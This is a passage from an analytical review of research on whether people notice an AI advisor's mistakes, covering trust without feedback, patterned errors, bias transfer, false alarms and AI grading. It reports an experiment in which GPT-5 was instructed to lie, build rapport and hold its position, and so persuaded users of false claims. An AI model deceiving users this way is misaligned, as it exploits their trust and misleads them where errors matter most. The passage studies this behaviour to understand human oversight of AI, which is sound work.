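Students without feedback followed all three models about as readily as students with feedback followed a model they knew had been right every time. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be suspicious at first and to rely on the model more as it proved itself. Trust also started high in the fourth experiment. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisors persuaded 50%. After four correct answers in a row, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which is not a significant increase. The researchers conclude that people start out trusting these models and may then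 lose that trust, rather than building it up over time.

That is mostly right, but the comparison with the first conversation understates the model's ability to earn trust. In the always-right group, every claim in the first conversation was true, while about half of those in the last were false and so harder to defend. The half-right group's first conversations also mixed true and false claims. When the researchers used those as the starting point instead, a good record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90%. The evidence for this increase is weak, and weaker still when they used all of the first conversations and adjusted for whether the claims were true. In any case, a model that starts by persuading four in five people has little room to improve.

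*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports four studies of how people weigh advice and how much they will pay for it. The studies found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. The paper connects this with a general tendency for bad information about someone to count for more than good. An ideal observer would also show some asymmetry, because when someone expects an advisor such as a chatbot to be nearly always right, a mistake is much stronger evidence about its reliability than a right answer.

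### Low ratings, and mistaken motives

The exit survey suggests that students had some awareness of the model's mistakes even without feedback. In the second experiment, where they got no feedback, students rated how often the model had said something wrong on a seven-point scale. They gave the always-right model 3.0 and both the half-right and always-wrong models 4.0, so they could tell that these two were worse than the always-right model, but not which of the two was worse. In the first experiment, where students got feedback, the ratings were further apart, at 3.0 for the always-right model, 4.6 for the half-right model and 5.6 for the always-wrong model.

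Jones and colleagues offer two explanations for why students gave the bad models higher error ratings without feedback. Students may have sensed that the model was unreliable, but too weakly to change what they did. Or they may have inferred that the model was wrong several times from the fact that they had rejected several of its claims. In that case, the ratings add no evidence beyond the rejections themselves. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even with feedback, students followed the always-wrong model more often than their low ratings of it would suggest.

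Students were even worse at telling why the model was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate misdirection as about equally likely for the always-wrong model, the half-right model (4.9 for each) and the always-right model (4.3 and 4.2), even though the consent form had warned them that the study involved some deception. The results without feedback were mixed. In the second experiment, students thought the always-wrong model was less likely to have made errors than the half-right model, and in the third they rated the always-wrong model as more deceptive than the always-right one.

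The two explanations can both be true, so a student who rated both as likely was not necessarily confused. But they call for different responses. If a model is wrong out of ignorance, it makes sense to keep relying on it for questions that should be easy for it. If it has instructions to mislead, it may be wrong on those questions as well, and a user who thinks its false claims are accidental errors will keep trusting it where it can do the most harm.

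### Why numbers reveal more than two-way choices

The participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's study could judge the quality of advice without feedback. According to Jones and colleagues, the task was to guess the year of a historical event, and each piece of advice gave a best guess and a range. People could use both to judge the advice. A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, shows that the advisor has little idea of the date. A guess of 1450 for the signing of the US constitution is absurd even to someone who doesn't know the right year. A guess of 1778, nine years out, may fit what a person half remembers and so count in the advisor's favour.

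Users can't see how far off an advisor is when a question has only two choices. Even the worst possible answer is one of the two options, and a user who is unsure will find it reasonable. For example, an advisor who thinks the constitution dates from 1450 and one who thinks it dates from 1778 would both correctly say that it came before 1800.

A rough calculation shows how much the form of the answer matters. Suppose a user's guesses at dates are typically off by about 20 years, a good advisor's by about 10, and a bad advisor's by about 60. (These are standard deviations, and the errors are independent and normally distributed.) The user's guess will then typically differ from the good advisor's by about 22 years and from the bad advisor's by about 63. An ideal observer who saw only these differences would gain about 2.5 nats of evidence per question that the bad advisor was bad, and would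 usually recognise it after one or two questions. Now suppose the same user and advisors, with the same knowledge, are asked only whether each event came before or after a date 20 years away from the true one. The user would agree with the good advisor 83% of the time and with the bad advisor 59% of the time. The evidence would fall to about 0.15 nats per question, and the observer would need about 20 questions.

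Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, asked people whether events of the 20th century came before or after a given year. Participants answered 15 questions with each of two computer-generated advisors, one right 80% of the time and the other 59%, and then chose which one to consult. Participants who had received feedback picked the better advisor 67% of the time. Those who had received no feedback picked it 45% of the time, which is no different from chance.

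Participants without feedback had very little evidence about which advisor was better. On their own, they answered only about 59% of the questions correctly, so by the researchers' figures they would have agreed with the better advisor 55% of the time and with the worse one 52%. An ideal observer counting agreements would need about a thousand questions to tell those rates apart at odds of 20 to 1.

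Without feedback, people were somewhat better at telling advisors apart on a task they were better at. In another of Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, participants saw two boxes for a fraction of a second and judged which held more dots. They were right 71% of the time and had 60 rounds with each advisor. The more accurate advisor was expected to agree with them 63% of the time, and the other 54%. Afterwards they chose the more accurate advisor 57% of the time. This preference was small but statistically reliable, so feedback is not strictly necessary even when there are only two possible answers. An observer counting only agreements would need about 200 rounds to tell the advisors apart reliably, so participants may well have also used their confidence in their own answers.

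Advice from a chatbot falls between a number and a two-way choice. A long answer contains details that a user may be able to check, just as they could check a date or a range. But a chatbot can also explain away an implausible answer, whereas a bare number comes with no explanation. Jones and colleagues suggest this is one reason their students did worse than the people in the older study.

### How far the chatbot result carries

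The finding that people without feedback fail to notice a bad chatbot comes from 225 undergraduates at one American university, not counting those who saw only hints. The older and more varied participants in the fourth experiment all had feedback. Nobody earned anything for answering correctly, and each student had only five conversations, all in one sitting. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year has had far more chances to notice its mistakes, and has sometimes suffered the consequences.

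The model was also unusually persistent, because its instructions allowed it to lie, told it to build rapport, and forbade it to change its position. An ordinary assistant without these instructions may drop a mistaken claim when a user questions it or give a different answer the next day, and either could make the user suspicious. The questions also made bad advice harder to notice, because the researchers had chosen them so that half of the answers students felt sure of would be wrong. An accountant asking about tax would start with much better knowledge and could learn more about the advisor from a disagreement.

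In one respect, though, the students had an easier task than most users, because their advisor was wrong every time, which is far worse than anything people would knowingly use. Users of an assistant that is wrong once in ten answers have far fewer mistakes to notice, and they have only those few to judge it by unless they look up the answers or someone tells them how accurate it is.

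## Are mistakes that follow a rule easier to notice than scattered ones?

Mistakes that follow a rule are easier to notice if users learn the right answers and can see what sets the bad cases apart. Otherwise the rule doesn't help them, and it can even hide the mistakes. An ideal observer with feedback could work out after about 16 claims that an advisor fails on foreign claims. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a simple game with a simulated advisor to test how well people solve this kind of problem.

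### The assembly line

In the game, objects move along an assembly line, and some are defective. An advisor named Marvin labels each object, and the player either accepts the label or presses a "compute" button that labels the object without Marvin. Accepting a right label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. After each choice, the player gets feedback and sees what they have earned.

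With these payoffs, one mistake cancels out four right answers, so accepting makes money only if Marvin is wrong less than 20% of the time. Players can earn a high score only by learning when Marvin is wrong. Learning to spot defects themselves doesn't help, because the game decides at random which kinds of object count as defective. This isolates the skill the researchers wanted to study, but it also removes the knowledge most real users have of their own cases.

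The researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of the game. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not really trying. That would also remove people who tried but failed to learn, so the results probably make learning look a little easier than it was.

Bansal and colleagues describe one worker's game with an AI advisor called Marvin. The objects varied in size, shape and colour, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The worker accepted a wrong label on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began overriding Marvin on small red circles. The worker then accepted wrong labels on three small blue circles before learning to override those too, and later made another mistake on a small red circle. After that, the worker realised that Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour, and played perfectly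 from then on. The five mistakes cost 80 cents, as much as 20 correct acceptances would earn.

Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45, because the worker's first rule was too narrow. Bansal and colleagues call this over-fitting, and contrast it with over-generalising, which here would mean distrusting Marvin on all small shapes. A player whose rule is too narrow loses 16 cents on each small blue circle, while one whose rule is too broad only misses out on 4 cents on each small square. A player who is unsure should therefore start with a broad rule and narrow it down, the opposite of what this worker did.

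### Simple rules and strict rules

Bansal and colleagues varied three things: how simple the rule was, how strictly Marvin's mistakes obeyed it, and how many features each object had.

A simple rule might be that Marvin is wrong about red squares, and a more complicated one that Marvin is wrong about red squares and small circles. Workers earned less with the complicated rule. Because some features are easier to notice than others, the researchers gave different workers equivalent rules, such as red squares for one and blue circles for another.

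Workers also generally earned less when the objects had more features. If each feature has two possible values, there are 12 rules of the "small circles" type when objects have three features and 180 when they have ten, but an ideal observer would need to see only about five more objects to find the right rule. A person can't keep track of 180 possible rules and has to start from whichever ones come to mind.

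To vary strictness, the researchers changed how often Marvin was wrong inside and outside the error region. In three versions, Marvin was never wrong outside the region and was wrong 100%, 85% or 70% of the time inside it. Workers learned all three of these one-sided rules, and the share making the best choice eventually reached 100%. In the fourth version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it. With this two-sided rule, the share making the best choice hardly improved and stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

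We can calculate how much harder the fourth version should be. Suppose objects have three features with two values each, and all eight kinds are equally common, so a rule such as "small circles" covers a quarter of the objects. The table shows how many objects an ideal observer would need to see, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the mistakes follow the true rule rather than being scattered. The last column shows the average profit from accepting a label outside the region.

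| Wrong inside the region | Wrong outside it | Overall error rate | Objects needed | Profit per acceptance outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 10 | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | 21% | 13 | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | 17.5% | 18 | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | 32.5% | 26 | 1 cent |

An ideal observer would need 26 objects to learn the two-sided rule, less than three times as many as for the strictest rule. The worker who struggled with small circles played well past round 45, so a game of that length would contain enough evidence to learn it. People's failure to learn the two-sided rule therefore seems out of proportion to its difficulty.

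One possible reason is that a player who has found the right rule can still lose money by following it. In this example, more than a third of Marvin's mistakes fall outside the region. Someone who correctly suspects small circles will occasionally accept a wrong label on a large square, lose 16 cents, and may conclude that the rule was wrong. Players also gain less from learning the rule, since one who knows it perfectly earns an average of 0.75 cents per object with the two-sided version, compared with 3 cents with the strictest one. Pressing "compute" every time earns nothing but is safe.

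Even the one-sided rules became harder to use as they became looser. In the 70% version, Marvin was right on some rounds where fewer than half the workers trusted it, which Bansal and colleagues take as a sign that looser rules make it harder to learn when to trust the advisor. But if those objects were inside the error region, the workers were right to reject Marvin's labels, because accepting a label there would lose 10 cents on average.

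Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate advisors can lead to different results, depending on the pattern of their mistakes. This is very likely true, but it is hard to vary only the pattern. If all kinds of object stay equally common, the two-sided advisor is wrong more often than the others. To bring its error rate down to 21%, the experimenters would have to shrink the error region from 25% of objects to 9%, and players would have far fewer chances to learn about it.

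The same problem affects the comparison between simple and complicated rules. A rule that covers both red squares and small circles applies to twice as many objects as one that covers only red squares. Even a player who knew it perfectly would earn less, because there would be fewer right labels to accept. The difference in the number of errors may also explain why workers did better when the rule mentioned more features, for example small red circles instead of small circles, even though such rules are longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this result to the errors being more specific. But a more specific rule also means fewer errors, so the result doesn't show that people find longer rules easier to learn.

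None of these versions of Marvin made purely scattered mistakes, so the experiment doesn't directly compare scattered mistakes with mistakes that follow a rule. The two-sided version comes closest, and the workers' failure to learn it suggests that people benefit little from a rule with many exceptions. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on people's mental models of AI, notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. For generative AI, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) leaves it to future work to determine whether it matters that users can easily learn the pattern.

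### Rules the user cannot see

Without feedback, players could not have noticed Marvin's mistakes, even if the mistakes had followed a strict rule. The game chose the defects at random, so a wrong label looked the same as a right one.

Feedback is not enough if the user can't see the feature that the rule depends on. Suppose the insurance clerk's advisor misreads every claim that arrives as a blurred scan, while the clerk works from a typed summary. The mistakes follow a strict rule, but the clerk's chance of noticing a pattern depends on whether the blurred scans come mostly from certain senders.

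If half of the foreign claims and about 5.6% of the others have blurred scans, the clerk sees an advisor that is often wrong about foreign claims and sometimes wrong about the rest, with the same overall error rate of 10%. An ideal observer choosing among ten kinds of claim would need about 85 claims to find this pattern, compared with 16 if the advisor failed on foreign claims and no others. If blurred scans are equally common in all kinds of claim, the mistakes look scattered to the clerk, who will never find out which claims to check.

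Sometimes the advisor lacks information that the person has. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient is taking their medication when the electronic record doesn't show it. If an advisor that relies on the record makes mistakes about patients who have stopped taking their pills, the doctor may be the only one able to see the pattern.

Today's language models also have error regions, but knowing what kind of mistake a model usually makes is less useful than it sounds. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested the reliability of 18 models and traced about 73% of their wrong answers to errors of visual perception, using another language model to sort the mistakes. That figure is a share of the wrong answers, and to decide whether to distrust the models on questions with pictures, a user would need to know how often they get such questions wrong. Visual errors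 affected only about 7% of all answers, so unless pictures were rare in the test, the models must have answered most questions with pictures correctly. A user who noticed that mistakes were concentrated in these questions would still have to tell the few wrong answers from the many right ones. Some would be hard to spot, since in 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

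Even when the feature is visible, the user has to think of it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people conclude from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, then could revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The questions came from 79 standard tests for language models, on subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

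For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This is often sensible, since an AI's mistake about contract law is weak evidence about its algebra. But it means that people would be slow to connect mistakes that don't look alike. The researchers had to search for pairs that did change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 responses. The changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them from the text of the questions, so people seem to share ideas about which questions are related.

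An advisor whose abilities don't match people's expectations can mislead them. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all of mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers. When Vafa and colleagues tested real models against the patterns in their survey, they found that larger models could do worse than smaller ones when mistakes had serious consequences, because a short interaction made people too confident in the larger models.

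### When doubts spread to other tasks

People can also generalize too broadly from the area where an AI makes mistakes. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether an AI's mistakes on one task affect how much people rely on it for another. The 611 participants played farmers and predicted how much water two made-up crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. They got a hint for the easy crop, to focus on the wind and ignore the temperature, but had to work out the formula for the hard crop themselves.

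Participants first studied 20 examples that showed the AI's errors on both crops, then made ten practice predictions for each crop with feedback. They then completed ten paid rounds without feedback. For each crop, they could use their own prediction or hand the decision to the AI without seeing what it predicted. The AI either made the best possible predictions for both crops or made large errors on one of them.

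The AI's record on one crop should not affect whether people use it for the other. Economists call this choice independence. The table shows how often participants handed each crop to the AI when the AI was as good at that crop as anyone could be, depending on how well it did on the other. The researchers ran the experiment in two settings. In one, chance pushed the crops' true water needs slightly up or down in every round. In the other, chance left them unchanged in four rounds out of five but could change them a lot in the fifth.

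| Crop | Effect of chance | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% |

In both settings, the AI's mistakes about the hard crop made people use it less on the easy one. This cost them money, because the AI's predictions were off by about 2,500 to 3,000 gallons on average, while their own were off by 8,000 to 9,000. They had already seen the AI predict the easy crop well about 30 times, so its record on the hard crop should hardly have mattered. But the two tasks were similar, and some participants may have been judging how good the AI was at irrigation in general.

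On the hard crop, the drop from 78% to 73% could be chance, and in the other setting people used the AI more when it was bad at the easy crop, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. Those participants rated the AI as less trustworthy overall but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop. They may have come to see it as a specialist because it was wrong about the easy crop in every round and usually exactly right about the hard one. But an AI with the opposite strengths got no such benefit. People may have been more willing to give up on that AI because they could predict the easy crop reasonably well themselves.

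Participants responded to which crop the AI was bad at. When it was bad at the easy crop, those who could beat it let the AI make only 10% to 20% of their predictions for that crop, while those who did worse than the AI still let it make about 55%. On the hard crop, everyone used the AI less when it made large errors, including people who would have done better by continuing to use it. In this experiment, it was easy to find where the AI went wrong because each crop had a name and participants could look up the AI's errors on each one.

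*Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) found a similar effect with a real language model. The researchers asked 32 bilingual writers to produce two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with help from a model that was better at English. Nobody told the writers how good its text was. Those who started in Spanish later used the model less for their English advertisement than those who started in English. This is weak evidence because each group had only 16 writers. Writers might also have needed less help with their second advertisement because they could reuse ideas from the first. But that would also have reduced use of the model for Spanish among those who started in English, and the researchers found some sign of an increase. How the writers used the model made no difference to how much money readers gave.

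Good impressions of an assistant carry over from one task to the next, as bad ones do. In a 2026 experiment, Biswas and colleagues found that people kept part of their opinion of an assistant when they moved to a new task. Once the researchers accounted for that opinion, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

The researchers treat starting afresh on a new task as the rational response, but this seems too strict. People who don't know how well an assistant plans travel might reasonably guess that a system with bad grammar was carelessly made. Carrying over part of an earlier impression is a mistake only if people keep it after seeing how the assistant does on the new task. People in this experiment did keep it for a while, because they were slow to revise their estimates.

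The effect on behaviour is probably modest. People who expected the assistant to be right were more likely to let it answer, and people who were confident in their own ability were less likely to. The researchers estimate that a 60-point higher opinion of the assistant at the end of one task would raise the odds of handing it a question at the start of the next by only about a third. This could still matter for someone who first tries a chatbot on something it does well. They would trust it more when they moved on to something it does badly, and would take longer to notice that anything was wrong.

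### Which pattern people notice first

A clerk who gets feedback on every claim will notice an AI advisor's mistakes sooner if they follow a strict and visible rule, because the clerk can use the rule to work out the error rate without counting mistakes. For example, if the clerk learns that the advisor fails on all foreign claims and no others, and the office's files show that a tenth of its claims are foreign, then the advisor must be wrong about a tenth of the time. This works less well if the rule has exceptions, because the clerk takes longer to find out which kind of claim is affected and still has to count mistakes both among those claims and among the rest. If the rule depends on something the clerk can't see or wouldn't think of, and mistakes occur independently, the clerk can only count them, and mistakes that follow a rule are no easier to notice than scattered ones.

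Without feedback, which mistakes are easier to notice depends on what the clerk knows. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of claim and the clerk can judge two of them unaided. If the advisor makes ten scattered mistakes in every 100 claims, the clerk can recognise about two of them. If all ten mistakes fall on one kind of claim, the clerk can recognise all of them if it is one of the two kinds they can judge, and none if it is one of the other eight. Most clerks would therefore notice the scattered mistakes first, but a clerk who can judge the affected kind of claim would notice the concentrated ones much faster.

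Outside the laboratory, feedback may also be scarcest where the mistakes are. An insurer often learns that it wrongly refused a claim only when the customer appeals. Suppose that half of domestic customers appeal when the advisor gets their claim wrong, but only one in twenty foreign customers does, perhaps because the forms are in a language they don't read well. For every 100 claims, an advisor with scattered mistakes would lead to about 4.6 successful appeals, and one that fails only on foreign claims would lead to 0.5. The clerk would hear about the scattered mistakes nine times as often, even though both advisors are wrong equally often and the foreign-claims advisor's mistakes follow a far simpler rule.

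## Does the direction of the mistakes matter?

Mistakes can also follow a rule by all being in the same direction. Suppose a teacher tries two AI advisors that mark essays out of 100. One, the low marker, gives every essay exactly five points too few. The other, the erratic marker, is also off by five points on average, but its marks are too high as often as they are too low.

If the teacher gets feedback, the low marker's constant bias is easy to notice and fix. After a few essays the teacher will see that its marks are always five points too low, and can add five to each. The teacher can't correct the erratic marker this way, and can only learn to give its marks less weight.

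Without feedback, the constant bias is harder to notice. If the teacher submits two equally good essays, the low marker gives both the same mark, while the erratic marker's two marks differ by about seven points on average. The low marker also ranks all the essays correctly, so the teacher can't find its mistakes by comparing its marks with each other.

The teacher can still compare the low marker's marks with their own. If the teacher's marks are typically off by ten points but right on average, an ideal observer would need about 24 essays to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the low marker is five points too low rather than exactly right. This works only if the teacher knows their own marks are right on average. A teacher who was five points too generous would see the same gap when comparing their marks with a perfect marker's, and could not tell from any number of essays whose standard was wrong.

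Seeing the low marks may also shift the teacher's own standard, so that later marks look right. If the teacher's standard moved 3% of the remaining way towards the low marker's after each essay, the gap would halve in about 23 essays. As the gap shrank, later essays would provide so little evidence that, on average, an ideal observer would never get past odds of about 8 to 1. The erratic marker would pull the teacher's standard up about as often as down, so it should stay roughly the same.

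### How far people's own judgements move

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether errors in one direction affect people differently from errors in both directions. In each round, their 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They did 30 rounds alone, then 30 with each of three simulated algorithms. One algorithm was always correct. A biased one gave answers that were never too low and averaged 25 points too high. A noisy one made errors about as large as the biased one's, but in both directions.

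In each round, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer, so they could not copy it. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone, 1.3 with the accurate algorithm and 1.2 with the noisy one. The constant bias had shifted the standard people used for their own estimates, which the noisy algorithm's scattered errors of the same size had not done. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block.

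These shifts are small compared with a lean of 25 points. In the main experiment, participants closed only about half a percent of the gap per round. A teacher whose standard moved at that rate would need about 27 essays to notice the low marker, instead of 24. So for an ideal observer, the main obstacle would be not knowing whose standard is wrong.

The participants could not have detected their new bias from their overall accuracy either. Their estimates were off by an average of 14.7 points with the biased algorithm and 15.0 points when they worked alone. Practice may have made them better at judging the dots, which offset the error the algorithm added by pushing their estimates to one side.

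At the end, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much each algorithm had influenced them, and they rated the accurate algorithm about one point higher than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot conclude that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, because by the study's measures it had changed their judgements as much as the accurate one had. That conclusion depends on how one compares two different kinds of change, an increase in bias and an increase in accuracy. The comparison with the noisy algorithm is more direct. Participants rated its influence about the same as the biased algorithm's, although only the biased one had left their estimates biased in one direction.

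In another of the experiments, the AI's bias was subtler, and people adopted much more of it. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad. The AI was an image classifier that the researchers had trained on the answers of other people, who had called 53% of the sets sad. The classifier exaggerated this tendency and called 65% sad. About seven in ten of its mistakes were happy sets that it called sad, and the rest were sad sets that it called happy.

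Fifty new participants judged each set, saw the AI classifier's answer, and could then change their own. Before working with the AI, they called 50% of the sets sad. Over 300 rounds with it, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's went from 51% sad in the first block to 61% in the last. The gap between how often they and the AI answered "sad" had shrunk from about 15 percentage points to 4, so by the end they had much less reason to think the AI called too many sets sad.

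Part of this effect came from participants knowing the advisor was an AI. When the researchers presented the classifier as another person, participants reached only 55% by the last block. Participants who saw real people's answers, labelled as such, showed no clear shift, though those answers also leaned less towards sad than the classifier's did.

A biased system may shift people's expectations without giving advice. In a third experiment, 50 participants looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Before and after seeing the pictures, they chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32% of the time before and 38% after, while 50 others who looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. The question has no right answer, so the experiment measured a change in expectations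 rather than a rise in errors.

### A bias that outlasts the advisor

If an AI advisor has shifted a person's standard, the person should keep making the AI's mistakes after it is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using a simulated AI and a made-up disease. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells. Half learned that more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and the other half learned the reverse.

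With the first version of the rule, the AI correctly labelled samples that were 20%, 30%, 60%, 70% or 80% dark, but it labelled every healthy sample that was 40% dark as diseased. Its mistakes were therefore systematic in two ways, since they were all on one kind of sample and all in the direction of disease. A participant who put the cut-off for disease at 35% dark instead of 50% would make exactly the same mistakes, and so would see nothing wrong with any of the AI's labels.

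In a first experiment with 169 students, those working with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples it got wrong, compared with 0.7 for those working alone. In two larger online experiments, people switched between working with the AI and working alone. The table shows the share of the 40% dark samples (or their equivalent in the reversed version) that people misclassified.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
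|---|---|---|
| 2: With the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2: Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3: With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3: Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes after it stopped advising them, though in the second experiment they made only about half as many. Working alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Those who had classified 93% of these samples correctly on their own got only 63% right when the AI began advising them.

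Vicente and Matute suggest two explanations for the lasting errors. People may have stopped looking carefully while they had the AI and been slow to start again, or they may have learned the AI's bias. Results on the other samples favour the second explanation. Samples that were 60% dark were as close to the correct cut-off as the ones the AI had misclassified, so careless people should have got both kinds wrong about equally often. But after the AI was gone, people who had worked with it misclassified only 1% or 2% of the 60% dark samples.

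Participants also classified some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI put an average of 3.7 out of five of these in the category that its bias favoured, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it. This would be expected if the first group's cut-off had moved below 50%.

When the researchers asked directly, 58% of participants who had used the AI in the second experiment said they had detected errors, as did 81% of all participants in the third. The question may have prompted some people to say yes. But if the 81% is right, people who detected some errors still followed others. Even if the other 19% had followed every one of the AI's wrong labels, those who detected errors must have followed about a fifth of the wrong labels for the average to reach 37%.

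Medical training does not reliably prevent people from following a biased AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

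Clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 points with the biased one. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. For biased models, the map could reveal that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in the elderly. Accuracy with these models still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw heat maps, which is not clearly better than the fall without them.

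The study shows that a biased model can do serious harm, but not that the direction of its mistakes caused the harm. To test that, the researchers would have needed a third model that was wrong equally often but in no consistent direction. Each clinician also saw only three of the biased predictions, which is very little evidence for working out that a model is treating old age as a sign of pneumonia.

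### False alarms and misses

When an advisor looks for something, such as a tumour or a mine, its mistakes can be mostly false alarms or mostly misses. A false alarm is easier to check because it marks a specific place. If a mine detector draws a box around a rock, the operator can look inside the box and see the rock. When the detector misses a mine, it draws no box, so the operator has to search the whole image without any hint that the search is worthwhile.

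The difference is greatest when the target is rare. Suppose that one sonar image in 100 shows a mine, and that a detector misses 22% of mines and raises a false alarm on 12% of images without one. In 10,000 images, it will find 78 mines, miss 22 and raise 1,188 false alarms. About 15 in every 16 alarms will be false, so an operator who checks ten alarms will probably think poorly of the detector. But only about one in 400 images without an alarm will contain a mine. An operator who checks ten of these images will almost certainly find no mines and may conclude that the detector never misses any.

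In the mine-detection experiment, participants' trust ratings did not differ clearly between the detector's low and high false-alarm rates, although the researchers had reasonably expected people to trust it less when its mistakes leaned towards false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that the 70 participants, recruited at a Canadian university, used the detector at both rates, with the same sensitivity each time.

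The task's design may explain why. Half of the images contained a mine, so alarms were usually right. In the low setting, 13% of alarms were false and 20% of images without an alarm contained a mine. In the high setting, these figures were 21% and 12%. Participants also had to search every image themselves and either click on a mine or report that there was none, so they had as much chance to discover a miss as a false alarm. Because they were novices and got no feedback during these rounds, they may have recognised few mistakes of either kind.

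The detector still affected people's own standards. When it raised more alarms, participants who had not been told its false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine, although there were no more mines than before. A similar shift occurred with the dots and the faces, and here too people's ratings did not reflect it.

More recent experiments have also not found that people resist false alarms more than misses. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the tissue task again and found no significant difference between an AI that made only false alarms and one that made only misses. Its participants, like the mine hunters, examined every case. The advantage of false alarms should be largest when people look only where the advisor points, as a busy radiologist or security guard might, but neither task tested that.

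### Marks that are too generous or too harsh

Language models often give evaluations, which can lean towards praise or criticism. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. The participants then saw scores and reasons from an AI judge based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had deliberately introduced errors by changing some of its scores by at least two points.

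The analysis covered 26 of these planted errors. Experts disagreed with 51% of the scores that were too generous, 40% of those that were too harsh, and 10% of the correct ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, so the experts could tell wrong scores from right ones to some extent, but they missed more than half of the wrong ones.

If the judge's job is to find faults in a video, a generous score is a miss because it passes over a real fault, and a harsh score is a false alarm because it reports a fault that isn't there. On this reading, the experts caught misses slightly more often than false alarms. They had scored each video before seeing the AI's scores, so when the AI passed over a fault they had found, they had their own low score to compare with the AI's. Dong and colleagues use the opposite labels, calling the generous errors false positives and the harsh ones false negatives, which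 could suggest that the experts were better at catching false alarms.

The difference between 51% and 40% is also weak evidence that direction matters at all. It comes from only nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones. The size of an error had a clearer effect, with experts catching 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Size alone could explain the difference if the generous errors were larger on average, even by less than one point.

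The experts revised only 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error from the AI and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert who has already given a reasonable score has no reason to change it after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

A much larger experiment tested whether people treat a harsh mistake differently when it comes from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four of the five answers correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. A checklist showed which answers were right,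 so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the suggestion came from a colleague or an algorithm.

Teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far these marks were from the fair mark on average, in points out of ten.

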